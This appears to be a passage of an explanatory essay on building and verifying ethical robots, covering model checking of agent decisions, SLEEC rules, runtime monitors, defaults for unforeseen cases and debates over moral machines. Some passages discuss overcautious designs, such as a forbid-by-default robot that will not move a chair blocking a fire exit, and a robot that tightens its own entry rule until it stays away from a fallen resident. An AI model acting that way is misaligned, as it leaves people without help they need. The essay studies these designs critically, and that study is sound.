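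The checker then goes back one step and tries the other input, in which the resident has withdrawn consent. The agent still intends to enter, so it does, and the property fails. The checker reports the whole sequence (consent, intention, withdrawal, entry) as a counterexample. A tester could easily miss this error, because it appears only if consent changes between two particular steps.

The programmer can fix the violation by making the agent drop its intention when consent ends. The checker then searches again and finds no violation. This result is a proof because the checker has tried every input in every reachable state.

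Bremner and colleagues describe the method as "a kind of exhaustive testing". Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent program until the program finishes or returns to a state AJPF has already examined, then backtracks and supplies different information. Because AJPF recognises old states, it can finish checking a program that could run forever.

### Why researchers check the decisions and not the world

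*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives the example of an agent with a rule to stop if it believes there is an obstacle. A checker can prove that the agent will try to stop whenever it has this belief, but not that the robot will stop whenever there is an obstacle, because the camera may miss it or the brakes may fail.

Researchers accept this limit because a belief such as "the resident consents" is either true or false, whereas a resident can move through a room in countless ways. By giving the agent every combination of beliefs, they can check its decisions without predicting what people will do. Engineers also already have methods for testing brakes and motors, because ordinary machines have these parts too. Fisher (2015) describes the proof as covering "not what system does, but what it tries to do" and why.

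This approach requires a decision-making program that has explicit beliefs and is separate from the rest of the robot's software. Dennis and Fisher (2024) acknowledge in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that systems that learn ethical behaviour purely from data are harder to verify, and that formal proof may not currently be possible for them.

### An unmanned aircraft chooses the least bad plan

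Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied model checking to Ethan, a programming language for BDI agents that choose between imperfect plans. They introduced Ethan in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and published a fuller account in 2016. An Ethan agent flying an unmanned aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan fails, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which lists the ethical principles each plan might break.

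In one case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The numbers show how serious each breach is, with 4 the worst:

| Plan | What it risks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting a person (3) |
| Continue | Hitting an aircraft with people on board (4) |

The agent compares the most serious breach in each plan, so it turns left. If two plans tie, it looks for the one with fewer breaches at that level, and then at the levels below. This strict priority order ignores how likely or severe a breach would be, so a slight risk of hitting a person counts as much as a near-certain collision.

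Dennis and colleagues ran the checker on another case, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and keeps coming after the unmanned aircraft turns right. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks a rule of the air, returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, and an emergency landing risks the same collision and two lesser breaches. The checker varied when the unknown aircraft appeared and disappeared, so each plan could succeed or fail.

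Formal verification proved four properties, one for each principle. Together, they establish that if the agent's chosen plan breaks a principle, every other plan still available breaks one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These four properties would also hold for an agent that chose the emergency landing over returning to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Ruling out that choice requires a further property about the lesser breaches. Dennis and colleagues say similar properties can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

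The researchers also varied the plans themselves. In one check, the checker tried every combination of breaches for unnamed plans, which tests whether the program follows its ranking. In another, the aircraft had to make an emergency landing and the checker varied which sites were available. It confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if there was no empty field. This check tests whether the ranking itself leads to decisions people would accept.

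Neither check tests the planner's notes, which the researchers wrote by hand for each case. If the notes left out people in a field, the agent might land there, and all the proofs would still be correct.

### Checking the consequence engine

In 2015 Dennis and colleagues checked a version of the consequence engine, which simulates each action before choosing one. The e-puck robots had moved through continuous space, which has infinitely many states, so the researchers replaced it with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. Two "humans" each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

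Formal verification proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that no human fell into the hole, because in some states the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not cross it. It did prove a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the human never falls in.

A proof of this kind doesn't show how often the robot has no safe path. The researchers exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. They found that the first human never fell but the second fell 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, where the hole cut it off from the second human.

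These figures describe the grid model, not the physical robots. In the model, the robot could reach any square in one step and at least one human always survived, but the physical robot often saved neither human.

The researchers also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action does too. The engine ranks a human bumping into something as worse than the robot falling into the hole, and they proved that it lets the robot fall only if every alternative is at least as bad by this ranking. The proof does not show that these priorities are sensible.

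Bremner and colleagues later checked the decision-making code that their Nao robot uses to compare options one law at a time. Software translated the relevant Python code into a model for the checker, which reduced the risk of verifying something different from what the robot ran. With two options to compare, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each of Asimov's laws took 43 to 52 seconds.

Bremner and colleagues gave up on the three-option case after a week. An attempt to prove that the robot always chooses something also failed, because the checker had supplied impossible information, such as that option A was safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. Once they excluded such cases, the proofs succeeded, but the model still had 1,708,076 states and each law took 64 to 76 hours to verify.

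They considered three options sufficient because their planner adds three when the original ones are unsafe. But in the rescue experiments, the robot compared five options, the original two plus the planner's three. The program compares options in pairs, so an error that appears only with four or five seems unlikely, but the search did not rule it out.

### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

Engineers can also check a robot's design before they build it. Yaman and colleagues translate each SLEEC rule into tock-CSP, which describes a system as a process that takes part in events. A special event, "tock", marks the passing of one time unit, here a second. The drone's rule about warning people becomes a process with two stages:

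1. Wait for the camera to start, then immediately check whether a person is nearby. If not, keep waiting.
2. If so, require the alarm before more than two tocks have passed, then return to stage 1.

The engineers draw the drone's design as a diagram of states and transitions, which software also translates into tock-CSP. A model checker called FDR then checks every sequence of events that the design can produce, ignoring events that the rule doesn't mention. The design complies if the rule's process allows all of these sequences.

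The drone's design passed the two-second rule but broke the rule against flying home within five minutes of an alarm. FDR returned this counterexample:

1. The wind is light and the temperature is 36°C.
2. The camera starts, a person is nearby and the battery is low.
3. The drone sounds the alarm.
4. One second passes.
5. The battery becomes critical and the drone flies home.

Engineers could change the design to make the drone stay, but it might then crash, so the rule probably needs a defeater for a low battery. But in tock-CSP, the process checks defeaters only once, just after the trigger. The new defeater would work in this sequence, but not if the battery ran low two minutes after the alarm. The care home's ten-minute ban on entry has the same problem. If the resident consented a minute after the robot reached the door, the ban would still apply, though staff would expect "unless the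 resident consents" to lift it.

The translation also handles chains of defeaters differently from SLEEC@run.time, where a defeater counts only if every defeater above it holds. In tock-CSP, the last defeater that holds takes effect whether or not the ones above it hold. Under the care home's combined rule about consent and falls, the tock-CSP version would send the robot in to a resident who may have fallen and hasn't consented, while SLEEC@run.time would keep it in the corridor. A proof about one version would not apply to a robot running the other, even though both come from the same text.

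Yaman and colleagues' second robot helps a person get dressed and can open the curtains. Under one of its rules, the robot must refuse to open them if the user is underdressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it must open them within 60 seconds. But according to the written description of the design, the robot opens the curtains only if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed. It would therefore refuse a distressed user's request, the opposite of what the rule requires. Somebody may have read "unless" as adding another reason to refuse. A checker can find this kind of mismatch by comparing the design with the rule.

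A checker cannot assess a rule about something the design leaves out. Of the 17 rules collected for the drone, nine mentioned events or measurements missing from its design, such as the pressure of its water spray.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

A decision that is right in one context can be wrong in another, so researchers also vary the background facts. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home built with Juno, a 2021 system for verifying ethical reasoning in changing contexts. The home used the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Its designers assigned −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe.

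They then tried to verify that the home would always evacuate people during a fire, day or night. The property failed at night, when people could see to leave only if the lights were on. The home was therefore using a bad effect, electricity consumption, as the means of saving people, which the doctrine ruled out. A weighted sum would have given +9 and allowed the evacuation.

The program applied the doctrine correctly, and each value and causal link looked reasonable by itself. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that having the people affected approve a list of values isn't enough, because they may not foresee its consequences. The Juno team could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity consumption as a side effect of the lights being on, rather than as the means of escape.

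Contexts can also change after installation, for example if a robot learns its users' preferences. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios, and flag any results that conflict with ordinary ethics. A care home could run the same checks whenever staff edit a rule, including a scenario in which a resident has fallen and cannot answer.

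### Checking the robot while it runs

Runtime verification checks what the robot actually does. A program called a monitor receives each event as it happens and compares the sequence so far with a specification. The monitor can detect faults that a model left out, but it covers only the current run and usually reports a violation after it has happened.

Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind an earlier proof still hold. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write the assumptions once, and software uses them both to limit the model checker's search and to generate a monitor. If an assumption stops holding, the monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, and the robot can respond.

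A predictive monitor tries to give earlier warnings. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, tested one on a simulated mission in which a rover inspects a nuclear waste store. If the rover measures high radiation, it must return to the entrance and abort. The monitor handles each event in two stages:

1. It checks whether the rover's design allows the event. If not, it rejects the event immediately.
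2. If so, it considers every future that the design still allows. A property is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and otherwise undecided.

After a high reading, the monitor concluded that the rover could not complete its mission. The rover aborted two events later. In a normal mission, the monitor established eight events before the end that the rover would visit every inspection point. In a care home, a similar monitor could detect that every route to a fallen resident was blocked and alert a nurse before the robot missed its deadline.

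These predictions assume the robot will keep following its design. If the rover ignored a high reading and continued its inspection, the monitor would detect this only when the rover made the forbidden move. Preventing the move would require runtime enforcement, which Ferrando and colleagues leave for future work.

Monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event for the rover. For an artificial model with 200 densely connected states, it took more than six minutes of preparation and then about 0.7 seconds per event, which would be too slow for a robot about to cross a threshold.

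### What a proof says about R1

For R1 with its exception for falls, a successful proof would show that the program never issues a command to enter when it believes that the resident has neither consented nor fallen. More generally, such a proof shows only that a program follows its specification, given its beliefs. RoboGuard's theorem has a similar limit, since it guarantees only that a plan satisfies the constraints a language model has written.

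"The robot never enters a bedroom wrongly" is a much stronger claim. It requires several further assumptions, which engineers have to support in other ways:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the care home | How engineers can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors produce correct beliefs | The robot registers a cough as "yes" | Measure error rates with real residents; add a second sensor |
| The motors carry out commands | The robot rolls over the threshold while braking | Analyse the controller; test braking; confirm the robot's position with a sensor |
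| The model matches the program | The model leaves out a software update | Translate the code automatically or check it directly; repeat the check after updates |
| The model includes everything that can happen | Two residents give opposite answers at the same door | Search with fewer restrictions; monitor the assumptions at runtime |
| The specification expresses what people mean | The ban ignores consent given after the robot arrives | Check specific scenarios; have staff and residents review the results |

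The evidence for these assumptions is usually weaker than the proof. A model checker can establish that a property holds in every state of a model, but a field test of a sensor gives only an estimated error rate. With the fall detector from the earlier example, most entries by a robot with a fully verified rule layer could still be needless. They would not contradict the proof, because the program would have registered a possible fall each time.

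## Cases that the rules do not foresee

A resident might ask the care-home robot to open the garden door at two in the morning. R1, R2 and R3 do not cover this request, so proving that the robot obeys them does not establish what it will do. Its designers need a default for actions that no rule covers. The robot can treat them as permitted, treat them as forbidden, or ask a person.

### Permit, forbid or ask

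If a robot permits actions that its rules do not cover, it will open an outside door for a resident, and a confused resident may wander out into the cold. If it forbids them, the door stays shut, which protects a confused resident but confines one who just wants some air. The robot would also refuse to move a chair blocking a fire exit if no rule mentioned chairs. Forbidding by default scores well on any test that counts only the harm a robot causes, but it works badly when somebody needs help.

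If the robot asks the nurse on duty, it may wait ten minutes for an answer because the nurse is busy with somebody else. A nurse who gets 40 such questions a night may start pressing "yes" without reading them. Sometimes there is no time to ask. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to act in an emergency before a person could answer. A robot that asks therefore needs a second default for when it gets no reply.

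That second default could be to freeze. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Fabio Fossa considers machines that freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation. He objects that they would no longer be autonomous and that few people would want them. In the same paper, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson recommend keeping a human in charge where people disagree about the ethics.

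Designers could also set different defaults for different actions. When no rule applies, the robot might be free to do things it can easily undo, such as moving a chair, but be forbidden to give medicine and required to ask about everything in between. At the garden door, it could call the nurse and stay with the resident until somebody comes.

This works only if the robot detects that a situation is unforeseen. Dennis and Fisher note that Ethan, the language used for the unmanned aircraft's agent, treats normal operation as ethical by default. But the robot may treat the request at the garden door as normal operation too. If its software records only "resident asks for door to be opened", it cannot distinguish a request made at two in the morning from one made at two in the afternoon.

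### Terms with unsettled edges

A rule can cover the right subject and still not settle a case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly applies to cars, but people could reasonably disagree about bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every general term has borderline cases like these. More careful drafting can't eliminate them, because the people who write a rule can't foresee every situation and haven't decided what they want in the ones they never imagined. When a child brings a toy car to the park, somebody has to weigh the child's fun against the peace of the park for the first time.

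The word "enter" in R1 raises the same problem. Suppose the robot stays in the corridor but reaches an arm through the doorway to put a glass of water on a table. Even perfect sensors, which would locate the arm exactly, would not settle whether the robot has entered. The answer depends on the rule's purpose. A camera held through the doorway is worse than an arm if R1 is meant to protect residents from being watched, but the arm is worse if the rule is meant to keep them from bumping into a machine in the dark.

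Courts settle such questions for people. Stenseke (2023) points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose so that judges can interpret them as new situations arise. A program has to return true or false for "enter" as soon as the arm crosses the threshold, even if nobody decided beforehand whether an arm counts. A language model could interpret the word afresh each time, as a judge would, but there would be no hearing or appeal.

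### Can a list of principles ever be complete?

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think the problem goes deeper than unclear words. They argue that the same consideration can count in favour of one action and against another. For example, a resident's enjoyment of something is usually a reason for the robot to help. But if the resident would enjoy frightening a neighbour, the enjoyment makes the action worse. If any consideration can count either way, a principle that always counts it the same way will be wrong in some cases, and no finite list of principles can capture good moral judgement.

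The obvious reply is to add a defeater, such as "unless the enjoyment comes from somebody's distress". A particularist will answer that this has exceptions too, such as a practical joke between old friends, and that the exceptions never run out. But a robot's rules may not have to cover them all. A machine that carries water and answers calls can do far less than a nurse, so its rules need to cover only a small part of morality. Charisi and colleagues similarly think that explicit rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context. This seems right, but even a robot with a narrow job will get requests that its designers did not predict, such as to open a garden door.

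Nurses also work under incomplete rules. Formosa and Ryan argue that people constantly make hard moral decisions despite disagreement, so disagreement is no reason to rule out machines that do the same. But people fill the gaps in their rules with shared judgement. Charisi and colleagues illustrate this with a problem called "Cake or Death", in which a machine is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake, a question no nurse needs a rule to answer. Language models now have much of this background knowledge, but a hand-written rule layer contains only what somebody wrote into it.

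A robot could instead learn from cases that people have already judged. Stenseke gives a formula for the number of cases needed when at least one candidate rule fits all the judgements:

n = (1/ε) · ln(H/δ)

Here H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the error rate the designers will accept, and δ is the chance that learning fails. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions describe each situation, and the designers want to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 1%. If the program considers every possible rule, the formula gives about 73 million cases. If it considers only rules that list which conditions must be true and which must be false, the formula gives about 2,500.

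The whole saving comes from assuming that the right rule is simple, which particularists deny. Somebody also has to choose the 20 conditions, and Charisi and colleagues argue that such a choice is, to some extent, a choice of moral theory. The 1% applies only to situations like those in the training cases, so it is no guarantee for a situation nobody foresaw.

### What perfect judgement would cost

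Even a robot with complete principles might not be able to apply them in time. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. Tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good but be horrible together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to try every combination. With 30 ingredients and one second per salad, trying them all would take about 34 years.

Actions can also combine badly. The table shows how long exhaustive search would take on a computer that can evaluate a million options per second:

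| Possible actions | Check each action against a rule | Find the best combination | Find the best order for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 20 microseconds | 1 second | 77,000 years |
| 30 | 30 microseconds | 18 minutes | 8 billion billion years |

Cleverer methods often avoid most of this work, but complexity theory shows that some problems stay hard in the worst case. Stenseke cites work by Lindner and colleagues on judging whether a plan is morally permissible. Checking whether the plan contains a forbidden act takes time proportional to the size of the problem. A utilitarian test, which requires the plan to lead to the best outcome, is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time. Tests based on avoiding harm are also hard.

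In another of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has fewer babysitters than children, and any child left alone may get into mischief unseen. A robot that patrols 40 bedrooms at night has the same problem, because while it checks one resident, its information about the other 39 goes out of date. Finding the best schedule is at least as hard as the utilitarian test. In the general case, finding out whether any schedule achieves anything at all is just as hard, which rules out even a guaranteed approximation.

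Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is less damaging than it sounds, since nurses aren't perfect either and a care home may rarely produce the worst cases. The more useful lesson is that a robot should start with a simple rule that gives it something reasonable to do at once, then use any spare time to look for a better plan. If it hears a thud, for example, it could first go to the door and call out.

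A robot can apply simple rules quickly because somebody worked out beforehand what it should do. Stenseke calls reliance on such rules "optimistic conservatism", since a better option may exist that the robot never looks for. In an unforeseen case, nobody has worked out what the robot should do, so it should start with an action that seldom hurts anybody and is easy to reverse.

### The case against moral machines

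Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the ethical governor and similar attempts to program robot morality "both misleading and dangerous". *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* objects to the comparison with a steam engine's governor. The engine's owner wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but the paper argues that whoever designs or operates an armed robot has a conflict of interest. An army, for example, may want its robots to obey the law, but it also wants to win, and the governor blocks attacks that might help it do so. Reisener and Lehr (2012), in the interview *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, quote Matthias as saying that autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

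Arkin told Robohub that the architecture's purpose was to work in more than one set of circumstances. The conflict of interest would also arise in those other settings. A care home, for example, could save on night staff by raising the robot's threshold for calling a nurse. It wouldn't have to reverse the robot's ethics, as Vanderelst and Winfield did in their experiment.

One remedy is to give control of such settings to somebody who gains nothing by relaxing them. Liability would also help. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour, which would give them a reason to make the rules work. Liability would probably be more effective in a care home, where families can sue, than in an army that investigates its own attacks.

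Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object to the common argument that robots need moral competence because engineers cannot predict every situation. They would rather keep unpredictable machines away from places where surprises could hurt people. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, but this is harmless because the program can only play the board game Go. For other machines, they recommend ordinary safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on somebody. They also argue that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

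One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples suggests that safety features are not enough. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but a breathalyser stops her car from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to decide what a machine should do. But the breathalyser is an ordinary safety device with no moral reasoning, and it traps her because it has no exception for emergencies. Restricting where people use it wouldn't help, since it is already where it is meant to be used, in a car.

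Formosa and Ryan reply that considering safety does not settle what a robot should do when it could prevent harm by acting, when it must choose between two people's safety, or when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. They say a toaster never needs to make such judgements, and they think other machines should make them only if handing them to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

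The people who build these systems defend them in different ways. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield agrees that robots with explicit ethics are not inevitable and doubts that using them in the real world is wise, but he calls the moratorium premature because only laboratory prototypes existed. Adam Poulsen wants robots to have "limited moral freedom". For example, a self-driving wheelchair could let an impatient user steer, then take back control if the user is about to hit something. This compromise is sensible because the designer has to foresee only a few situations in which the wheelchair makes a choice.

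Researchers still disagree about whether to develop moral machines. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found one openly in favour, two against and seven neutral. A single reviewer selected the papers, so these numbers are a poor measure of opinion in the field.

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes a shift towards systems that help people think through a moral decision instead of making it for them. At the garden door, such a system could send the nurse the resident's name, the temperature outside and whether the resident often goes out at night. The nurse could then answer in seconds, but this doesn't help if the nurse can't answer.

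*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) raises the objection from virtue ethics that a machine might behave exactly as a good person would and still not act for the right reasons. That may be a good argument against calling the robot moral, but it matters less to the resident at the door, who mainly needs the robot to do the right thing.

### Who may change a rule

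After an unforeseen case, people will want to amend the rules. This can be technically easy, since SLEEC@run.time can load new rules while the robot is running and a language model can rewrite a constitution by itself. It is harder to decide who has the authority to change the rules.

Charisi and colleagues suggest that regulators set general standards, designers add codes that go further without contradicting them, and users enter their own preferences. But they treat users and owners as one group, although in a care home these are different people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. The law allows the resident to drink it, but the home might limit residents to two glasses, and the daughter who pays the bills might prefer that the resident have none.

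Charisi and colleagues cite a poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink, in which the answer depended on who owned the robot. Ownership seems a poor basis for the decision. Residents of a care home would have less control over a robot the home supplied than over one they had bought, although both would serve them in the same bedroom. A better principle is that the person who bears the consequences decides, if they can understand the choice and nobody else is at risk. The resident would then decide about the drink, and the home would set the robot's speed limit in the corridors.

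The law should override both, but it may not settle who is responsible when a rule has bad results. Reiter and colleagues say that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act often lack clear guidelines on liability for a machine's moral decisions. During a dispute, the robot could keep following the old rule and refer each disputed case to staff.

Designers might also let the robot amend its own rules within limits. According to Formosa and Ryan, the guilt component in Arkin's design can only make constraints stricter. This is a reasonable precaution for a weapon, but in a care home, a robot that tightened R1 every time it woke somebody might eventually stay out of a room where a resident had fallen.

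Before a change takes effect, somebody should check what the new wording literally requires. Charisi and colleagues write in their summary of a planned German policy for driverless cars that property damage "takes always precedence over personal injury". Most readers would understand this to mean that a car should hit a fence to avoid hitting a person, but a programmer who followed the wording literally might make the car do the opposite.

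Staff could then run the old and new versions of the rules on the robot's records from the past month and review every decision that differs. Suppose after a fire they let the robot enter any room where it detects smoke. The comparison might show that it would have gone into bedrooms a dozen times because of burnt toast in the kitchen next door. Staff could fix this by requiring the smoke to be stronger inside the room than in the corridor. The records cover only past events, so staff should also test a few invented cases, such as a fire that has filled both the room and the corridor with smoke.
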